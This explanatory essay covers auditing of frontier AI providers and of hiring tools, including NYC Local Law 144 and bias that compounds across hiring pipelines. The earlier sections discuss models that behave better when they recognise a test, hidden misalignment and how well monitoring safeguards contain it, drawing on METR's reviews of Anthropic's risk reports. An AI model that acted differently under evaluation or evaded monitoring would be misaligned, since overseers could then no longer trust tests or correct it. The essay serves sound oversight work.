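| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

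The main divide is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the lower two levels, an auditor can find mistakes and carelessness but assumes that the company is not trying to deceive her. At the upper two, she tries to rule out deception. That is much harder, because she needs to know that she has seen everything relevant, and an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when they wrote, and the dates they give for both assume large investments soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the US and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

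A high level of assurance does not mean a good result, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### An audit of a model provider, step by step

Suppose an auditor has six months, roughly an AAL-2 engagement, at the company whose model runs inside the CV screener. She starts by collecting the company's claims from its safety policy, risk reports and published test results. For each claim, she decides in advance what evidence would be enough, and ideally registers her tests and pass marks before seeing any results.

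Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is more advanced than the science, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An auditor can do little with a statement that a model is safe, but can check a statement that a particular committee approves every release after seeing the results of five listed tests.

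An auditor can check whether a company followed its own release rules by comparing release checklists, decision records and the log of concerns that staff passed up to management. If the rules require testing to finish before approval, and the committee approved a release on 3 March but the last test finished on 9 March, the company broke its own rule, whatever the test found. She usually has to work from samples. If the company skipped a required test in three of 60 releases and she examines ten at random, she has a 57% chance of missing all three.

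The auditor next examines the training and evaluation records. She repeats some of the company's tests, which can reveal whether it published only its best results. She also checks how it used its computers. For example, 20,000 chips available for 90 days could have run for 43.2 million chip-hours. If the training logs, customer use and known idle time account for 38 million, the company should be able to explain the remaining 5.2 million, which would be enough to run about 2,400 chips for the whole period. At AAL-2 she sees only samples of these records, so she could not rule out a hidden training run.

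She then runs tests of her own. She tests a version of the model without safeguards to see how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. She also red-teams the safeguards, attacking them in whatever ways she can think of. She can compare statistical patterns in the answers of the model she tested and the model customers use to confirm that they are the same. The company should promise not to keep her questions or train on them, and she can hide distinctive strings in them to find out later whether it did. A model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in ordinary use, which weakens any evidence from its behaviour.

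The lead auditor interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to fill gaps in the documents, and asks them to describe a recent release from start to finish. If the policy gives the safety team a veto and nobody on the team remembers being able to use it, the policy is worth little. To test security, she or a specialist subcontractor examines who can copy the weights, enter the training systems or alter the data, and tries to break in. If a specialist does this work, she needs to see the findings, because a break-in might undo safeguards that passed every other test.

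Before the auditor finishes her report, the company can correct factual errors and respond to the draft, and she records its objections. The report states its scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, her conclusions and reasons, and what the company should fix. The board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary that she has confirmed is fair. If the company refused her access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want her to assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors may do.

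### Internal audit and the Code of Practice

Developers can release several models between an outside auditor's visits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year would arrive after about three new models. The paper proposes that developers set up an internal audit function, as listed companies and banks already do. This function checks the company's governance, risk management and controls throughout the year. It reports directly to the board, so the managers whose work it criticises cannot simply suppress its findings.

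An internal audit function can cover parts of the company that outside evaluators have mostly ignored. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of work:

- At the model level, auditors check tests of dangerous abilities and the reliability of filters. This gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly as users find new ways round the safeguards.
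- At the system level, they check access controls, monitoring, incident response and the protection of weights. These change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary IT skills can do much of the work.
- At the governance level, they check who can approve or stop a release and how warnings reach the board. This is the cheapest work and stays valid longest, but it shows least about the model.

Combining all three costs the most, but one check may then reveal a weakness that another misses. Regular system-level checks ought to find faults like Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap.

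An internal audit function can include people from outside the company. The company can appoint a permanent head of audit to bring in outside specialists, and give each specialist only the information they need. This reduces the risk of leaks and adds skills the company may lack, although the head of audit still depends on the company for a salary. Brundage and colleagues do not consider an internal audit function independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. It can still make an outside audit much better by keeping records and following up on repairs after the auditors have left.

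The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, has a similar requirement. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must define, assign and document responsibility for assessing how it identifies, prioritises, reduces and monitors systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The results go to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight. The Code does not specify whether the company should use its own staff or an outside firm. The written assignment is useful evidence for an auditor, who can ask the person named in it what they assessed, when, and what the board did about it.

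### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 and METR's response to it show how such a review works with limited access. The 186-page report covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. The expected harm is low from both known misalignment and hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Safeguards would probably contain the first two kinds of misalignment and are "somewhat likely" to contain the third. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk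 of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

This is much closer to something an auditor can check than a general promise of safety, but she needs to know what probabilities the words stand for. Suppose "somewhat likely" to contain the problem means 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that hidden, pervasive misalignment exists, the chance that it exists and the safeguards fail to contain it is 0.4%. If "very unlikely" means 10%, that chance is 4%.

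Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all of its own conclusions.

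Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Access to even one confidential document changed what an outsider could conclude. A rating based on limited capabilities also needs to be reassessed for each more capable model, even if the safeguards haven't changed.

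On the scale above, this review was at the bottom of AAL-1 or just below it. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR had access to internal materials and drafts of Anthropic's report, received written answers to its questions, and interviewed staff.

METR had much deeper access when it reviewed another part of the August report, on the risk that models automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies use such thresholds to decide when to strengthen their precautions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the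 same section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In all three reviews of 2026, METR questioned Anthropic's evidence or its thresholds, even where it agreed that the risk was low. A buyer who read only the rating would not know that METR considered some of the grounds for it weak.

### Illinois and the White House accord

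Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but Illinois now requires outside audits by law. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, update it annually, and publish a transparency report before releasing a new or modified frontier model. California and Virginia have so far focused on who may act as an auditor.

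The developer writes the framework it is audited against, which leaves the standard of safety largely open. Illinois has followed the approach of California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes that approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check it. An auditor can then report that a company fully complied with its framework, even if the framework requires very little. Brundage and colleagues found the same weakness in existing laws generally, which mostly require a company to have some safety policy and say little about what it must achieve. Transparency Coalition's account of the Illinois law doesn't mention a minimum level of assurance either. An annual audit could mean three weeks of testing or a year of close inspection, and the public would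 learn very different things from each.

The other new commitment is national but voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (the White House's December statement names SpaceX instead). As Mascellino describes it, the accord has four layers:

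1. The company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company repairs what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The accord contained no deadlines, but the White House announced several after a meeting on 3 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" convene its board committee to review compliance.

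The companies are thus to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The auditor's task is also vague. In September, the task was to assess whether the controls work. The December statement refers to a team and an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models continuously under a different kind of contract. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The December commitments do not specify the level of assurance, what the auditors may see or whether anyone will publish their findings. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

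Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. If the CV vendor rents its model through either company's cloud service, the accord might cover the model's developer but not the company that runs the model for the vendor. Neither Illinois nor the White House has addressed who should pay the auditor.

### Whether the audit helps the buyer of a hiring tool

An employer might object that it learns little from this about the product it wants to buy. Suppose the auditor confirms that the provider followed its release procedure, soundly tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks and protects its weights well. The CV screener could still favour men because of the parser, the integrator's instructions or the employer's cut-off score, none of which the provider's auditor would have seen. The warning that safe components can make an unsafe system supports this objection.

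The scope of the audits is another problem. The Illinois framework covers catastrophic risk, and the White House accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Biased hiring would fit Brundage and colleagues' scheme only as unintended behaviour that could cause large-scale harm. A small bias at one employer might not qualify, though the same bias across hundreds of employers probably should. Even so, an auditor checking whether a model could help someone develop biological weapons is unlikely to test for hiring bias unless her contract requires it.

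Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments, but they argue that an audit of a downstream company can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model that company uses. In the CV example, the integrator's auditor needs to know that the model stayed the same from January to June to rely on results from that period. The provider's auditor can check this in the release records, while the integrator often has only the provider's word. If the screener begins to rank women lower in April, those records could show whether the provider changed its model or filters that month, which would narrow the search for a cause.

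Sharing the work would also save money. If 200 integrators use the model, a $1 million audit comes to $5,000 each, far less than any integrator would pay to investigate the provider on its own, assuming the provider gave it access. A provider's auditor could add a standard set of paired CVs, identical except for the name, to her tests and publish the results for each version of the model. Integrators could then concentrate on what their own instructions and software add.

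The reply therefore holds for faults that come from the model or from changes to it, provided that the auditor looks for them and customers can see the findings. The commitments made so far do not ensure that auditors will look for faults that affect hiring or that customers will see the results. A vendor that wants this evidence would have to ask for it in its contract with the provider, and a small vendor has little power to insist.

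## The case for auditing the system where it is used

An employer can investigate a CV screener without waiting for the model provider or the vendor to do so. It has records of who applied, whom the screener recommended and who got an interview, and an auditor can use these to check the screener's results. Advocates of auditing at deployment also argue that this is the stage where people are harmed, and that the amount of harm depends heavily on how the employer uses the product.

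Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the screener scores them all. Fifty men and 50 women score above the median, but the 30 highest scores go to 20 men and 10 women. An employer that interviews the top half selects men and women at the same rate, while one that interviews only the top 30 selects women at half the rate of men. Both employers bought the same screener, so an auditor who examined only the screener could not know which result to expect.

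The harm a hiring system does also depends on what it is used for. A score that decides which CVs a recruiter reads first does less damage than one that triggers an automatic rejection. A screener that works well for warehouse jobs may work badly for nursing jobs. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a system trained on one company's data can show bias when another company uses it on a different pool of applicants.

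Results are also easier to measure than causes. An auditor can count interviews without seeing the model's weights, its training data or the vendor's code. The count includes the effects of every earlier stage, including faults that arise only when several selection steps combine. But the employer may not have all the records. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that auditors need and have no obligation to share it.

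### A deployment audit, step by step

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic audit studies and describes four common stages, which are finding out what harm to look for, choosing a standard, measuring performance, and telling people who can act on the result. At the employer, the auditor starts looking for harms by finding out which jobs the screener is used for, what problem the employer wanted it to solve, and whether staff now use the scores for anything else, such as promotions.

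She then checks the legal basis. For the CV screener, she asks what allows the employer to process applicants' data this way, whether applicants received any notice the law requires, and whether a person has to make the final decision. A public agency also needs legal authority for the decision itself. The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, and its duties for deployers include human oversight, monitoring outcomes and telling applicants about the screening.

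Next, the auditor examines local data. She compares the employer's applicants with the people whose CVs the vendor used for testing. She also compares a sample of perhaps 200 CVs with the fields that the parser extracted from each. If the parser drops foreign degrees, the employer will lose qualified applicants before the model has scored anyone.

To calculate error rates by group, she needs an independent judgement of who was qualified. She could ask experienced recruiters to reread a random sample of CVs without the names or scores. Suppose they judge 100 men and 80 women to be qualified, and the screener rejected 20 of those men and 28 of those women. It wrongly rejected 20% of qualified men and 35% of qualified women. Selection rates alone would not have shown this, because they do not separate qualified applicants from the rest. The recruiters have biases of their own, so two of them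 should read each CV, and she should report how often they disagree.

An auditor also has to find out what staff do with the output. If the screener recommended 2,000 rejections and recruiters overturned 20, the screener may be right 99% of the time, or the recruiters may not be checking its recommendations. The time recruiters spent on each file is a useful clue. A better test is to give them a practice batch in which the auditor has marked 50 strong CVs for rejection. If they accept 45 of those rejections, human review offers applicants little protection.

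She should also count overrides by group. If recruiters reinstate 15 of 300 rejected men but only 3 of 300 rejected women, they widen the gap the software created. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research showing that biased recommendations change recruiters' decisions, so the software and the staff may not correct each other. Interviews help explain such figures. Birhane and colleagues describe an audit of child-welfare algorithms that used workshops with front-line workers and affected families.

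Next, the auditor takes a sample of complaints and appeals and checks who reviewed each one, whether that person could change the decision, and how long the review took. When an appeal succeeds, she asks whether the employer looked for other applicants with the same problem. A small number of complaints is weak evidence that the system is working well, since many applicants do not know that software read their CVs.

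Finally, she checks how the employer monitors the screener between audits. The employer should record each change to the product or the cut-off score and recalculate the results afterwards. It should also decide in advance what result would make it pause the system, and who can order the pause.

### Paired applications

Selection rates can show that women do worse without showing whether their sex is the reason. In a paired-application test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as whether the name suggests a man or a woman. Any consistent difference in the outcome comes from that attribute or from whatever else the name suggests.

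Researchers used similar tests on human recruiters long before companies bought CV screeners. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, assigning the names at random. About one in 10 CVs with white-sounding names received a callback, compared with about one in 15 with Black-sounding names.

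Software makes the test cheaper. Suppose an auditor runs 500 pairs of CVs through the screener, and it treats both CVs alike in 458 pairs, selects only the man in 30, and selects only the woman in 12. If the name made no difference, the 42 pairs with unequal results should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.8% of the time. A language model can give different answers to the same CV, so the auditor should run each one several times to find out how much of the disagreement is random. She should also send some pairs through the employer's normal application process, because testing only the software leaves out the recruiters.

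A screener can pass this test and still disadvantage women. If it penalises career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, it will select fewer women even though swapping the names changes nothing. The auditor could test for that with pairs that differ only in the career break, but she has to think of it first. It therefore makes sense to use selection rates to find a gap and paired applications to look for its cause.

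*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the same idea to individual decisions. Its method, AIBF, refers a decision to a person when the measured bias exceeds a threshold. A threshold that is too low sends reviewers too many cases, while one that is too high misses harm. In the paper's tests, a threshold tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another, so the paper recommends setting it separately for each deployment.

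### What New York City's Local Law 144 requires

New York City has tried to make audits at deployment compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion, and gives them three main duties:

- An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, comparing results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
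- The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- Candidates must receive notice that the employer will use such a tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The rules require certain calculations, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors must largely decide for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

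The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same CV screener and only one would need an audit, because the other describes its score as one factor among several.

### How much an impact ratio shows

The law's central measure is the impact ratio. If the screener selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

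That figure is exact for these 200 people but only a rough guide to how the screener would treat the next 200. If the screener had selected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.80. Even a tool that selects 35% of each sex in the long run would produce a gap of ten or more people, in either direction, about 16% of the time.

An approximate 95% confidence interval shows the range of long-run ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people have selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the auditor takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)], and converts the two results back into ratios. For the 200 applicants, the square root is 0.196 and the interval runs from 0.51 to 1.10.

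| Applicants of each sex | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

With 100 applicants of each sex, the result is consistent with a tool that selects women at half the rate of men and with one that slightly favours women. At these selection rates, the employer would need about 3,600 applicants of each sex for the whole interval to fall below 0.8.

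The usual benchmark of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 generally has to show that its procedure is job-related. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights laws, has called the benchmark "merely a rule of thumb".

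Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 can comply fully. An employer that uses a tool without an audit breaks the law, even if the tool is unbiased. Other discrimination laws still apply to both.

For tools that score applicants, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. In the example at the start of this section, 50 men and 50 women scored above the median, so the law's ratio would be 1.0. It would still be 1.0 for the employer that interviewed only the top 30, even though that employer selected women at half the rate of men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. An auditor who visits the employer could use its actual cut-off instead of the median.

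### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers drew the employers mainly from those that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample probably underrepresents employers that recruit for low-paid work. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct mistakes.

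They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

The 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such software, might have decided that their tool falls outside the definition, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report is violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

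Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but there is reason to suspect that employers published selectively. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A published ratio below 0.8 can help someone who sues the employer. Schwartz and Perry's *Key New York employment law changes workers need* explains that under New York State law, once a worker shows that a neutral policy has a disproportionate impact, the employer has to justify the policy. An employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer risking a city fine to publishing a low ratio.

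Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This share can be much higher than the 2.3% of ratios that fell below 0.8 in the earlier study because one audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and all their combinations contains 23. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, and the chances were independent, 42% of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

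Some low ratios are also likely to be due to chance. If a tool gave every applicant a 40% chance of selection, and there were 14 groups of 50 applicants each, the least-selected group would typically have a ratio of around 0.55. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some unstable ratios but often means that the audit has no results for Indigenous applicants.

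Missing data add more uncertainty. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move each ratio by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose the earlier example had 20 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them women. If the screener rejected all 20, the women's selection rate would fall to 30/120, or 0.25. If it selected all of them, the rate would rise to 50/120, or 0.42. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.40 gives an impact ratio between 0.63 and 1.04.

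In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

Many of the audits were only loosely connected to the employer that published them. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, or to use test data when there are too few real cases. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from different employers that seemed to contain the same results, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer in question. In some audits based on test data, the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. An employer can therefore comply without anyone measuring what happened to its own applicants, so the law only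 partly tests the case for auditing at deployment.

The audits were also narrow. The law does not require audits to cover disability, age or pregnancy, and almost no auditor went beyond its requirements. Bogen accepts that measuring one defined harm can be a good way to prompt action, but warns against doing so at the expense of a broader search for problems.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read their procedures, reviewed complaint records and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

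The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). Some complaints may never have reached the department, since 75% of the test calls did not, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law.

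The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem. The staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted the results. One company may account for several of these. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover those that ignored the law altogether.

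Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Although it had done little to look for non-compliance, it saw no evidence that the problem was widespread, and it also cited limited resources.

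The department may now be changing course. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, emphasises enforcing existing laws on AI. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

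### Full access in Rotterdam

The New York audits consist mostly of output figures. An investigation of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model shows what fuller access can add. The Dutch city used the model until 2021 to help decide which of about 30,000 benefit recipients to investigate. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model and a list of its 315 inputs, and described their tests in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

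They invented recipients and changed one characteristic at a time, much as in a paired-application test. The model gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. An auditor with a list of everyone the city had flagged could have found some of these differences, but would have struggled to separate the effect of sex from that of having children.

She certainly would not have discovered how the city's software handled caseworkers' comments. It recorded only whether a caseworker had written something in a given field, so praise and criticism had the same effect on a person's score. An auditor needs to see how the software prepares its inputs to find a fault like this. The city could then correct the fault without waiting to see whom the model flagged next.

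Rotterdam could hand over the model because it had a copy. Other public bodies may not know which systems they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools. An auditor of government deployments may therefore have to find them first.

### Whether the deployer can do anything about a bad result

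An employer that rents a CV screener has neither the model nor the vendor's code. If its audit gives a ratio of 0.75, it cannot retrain the model or repair the parser, and it may never learn which of them caused the gap. Local Law 144 still places every duty on the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. The city has limited options because it can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

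The employer can still act without knowing the cause. It can change the cut-off score, stop using the screener for certain jobs, have a recruiter read every rejected CV, or switch to another vendor. Before signing a contract, it could also run the screener on last year's applications, compare the selection rates, and refuse to buy the product if the vendor cannot explain a large gap. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere.

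This answer works well for the employer's own applicants. It does less for everyone else, because the vendor can keep selling the same product to employers that have not tested it. The vendor has a reason to investigate if it loses enough customers, but it will hardly notice a small employer's refusal.

Refusing the tool could also leave applicants worse off. If recruiters working without it had selected women at 0.65 times the rate of men, returning to the old process would widen the gap. Local Law 144 does not require any figures for human reviewers, so employers and applicants cannot use the published audit to compare the tool with recruiters. An auditor at the deployment stage can make that comparison by calculating the same ratio for the period before the employer bought the screener and checking that the jobs and applicants were similar.

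## The case for auditing every stage and the connections between them

An employer that audits only its CV screener has checked just one of the steps that decide who gets a job. Suppose 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply, and the screener passes 800 of the men and 680 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.85, above the usual benchmark of 0.8. A second product then scores recorded interviews and recommends 400 of the remaining men (50%) and 289 of the remaining women (42.5%), which is also a ratio of 0.85. But 20% of the men and 14.45% of the women get through both steps, a ratio of about 0.72. Two auditors, each checking one product, could correctly report that it met the benchmark even though the whole process did not.

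The ratios multiply because an applicant's chance of passing both steps is her chance of passing the first times her chance of passing the second once she reaches it. With more steps, gaps that each look acceptable soon combine into a large one.

| Number of steps | Combined ratio if each step has 0.85 | Ratio each step needs for a combined 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
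| 3 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

A later step can also make up for an earlier one. If the screener's ratio is 0.75 and the interviews then favour women by a factor of 1.12, the combined ratio is 0.84. An auditor who saw only the screener would report a failure.

The employer's auditor can find the 0.72 by counting the final recommendations, but only after 4,000 people have applied. Even then, no single party is at fault, and each vendor can show the employer a satisfactory audit of its own product.

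### Fair parts and unfair systems

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) worked out in *Fair Pipelines* when the multiplication also holds for qualified applicants. If qualified women pass the first stage at (1 + ε) times the rate of qualified men, and the second at (1 + δ) times, they pass both at (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the men's rate. In one of their examples, 90 majority applicants and 10 equally qualified minority applicants apply for two jobs. The company triples the minority's relative chance of an interview, then cuts its relative chance of a job offer to a third. On average it hires 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, the same as if it had shown no preference. An auditor who looked only at the interviews would report strong favouritism towards the minority.

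The formula holds only if both stages define "qualified" in the same way, and often they don't. Some people could do the job well but have poor CVs because nobody showed them how to write one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women could do the job, and 90 of the men but only 60 of the women have strong CVs. The screener passes all the strong CVs and only those, and the interviewers choose half of the men and half of the women they see. Each stage treats men and women equally by its own standard, but 45 of the capable men get an offer, compared with 30 of the capable women.

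Related research starts from individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved that two systems can each satisfy this principle but violate it together. Their main example is advertising, which affects who applies for a job. Suppose an employer advertising a job and a grocery company bid for the same space on a web page. Two women are equally suited to the job, and the employer bids to reach each of them half the time. The grocery company bids for the first woman 60% of the time, because she has just had a baby, and for the second 20% of the time. It outbids the employer whenever both bid, so the first woman sees the job advert 20% of the time and the second sees it 40% of the time.

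If the employer notices that too few women see its advert, it may bid more to show it to women in general. The advert can then reach similar numbers of men and women but still miss most new mothers, which an audit by sex would not reveal. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately cannot reliably establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

The damage can be worse when a later decision depends on who else got through. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Every applicant has the same chance of being hired, but the company always puts minority recruits in teams with a more qualified colleague from the majority. It could do this out of malice or to give them a mentor. Minority recruits then have little chance of promotion, although an auditor would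 find equal chances of being hired and promotion on merit within each team. Dwork and colleagues show that even two stages can produce arbitrarily large unfairness in this way.

*From Models to Systems* (2024) notes that studies of such pipelines have reached similar conclusions whether they used group or individual measures of fairness, so the result does not depend on one disputed definition. However, these studies rely on proofs and constructed examples, which show what can go wrong but not how often.

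### What an upstream change does downstream

The parts of an AI product also mix in ways that the steps of a hiring process do not. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary modular components to Lego bricks and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Once the integrator has fine-tuned a model on old CVs, nobody can easily separate the model provider's contribution from the agency's. There may also be links the integrator cannot see. For instance, if some of the agency's CVs were already in the provider's training data, the screener could be overconfident about similar CVs.

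Hopkins and colleagues tested what happens when explanations are combined along a chain. Suppose the law requires an employer to explain a rejection, and the hiring tool depends on models from other companies. The tool's developer cannot examine those models, so it combines its own explanation with the ones its suppliers provide. Each explanation estimates how much a small change in the input would change the output, and the developer multiplies these estimates. If every estimate in a five-stage chain is 10% too high, the combined estimate is about 61% too high, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

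Errors can partly cancel out, but Hopkins and colleagues proved that the upper limit on the expected error grows exponentially with the length of the chain. In simulations, they compared combined explanations with explanations made by someone who could query the whole system. The two differed more as the chain got longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. Applicants who followed the combined explanation also had to change more about themselves to get a different decision, because it pointed them in a less useful direction. The simulations used small networks and artificial data, so their exact numbers are weak evidence about real products. An auditor could check a real CV screener directly by changing rejected CVs as the explanations suggest and running them through the whole product again.

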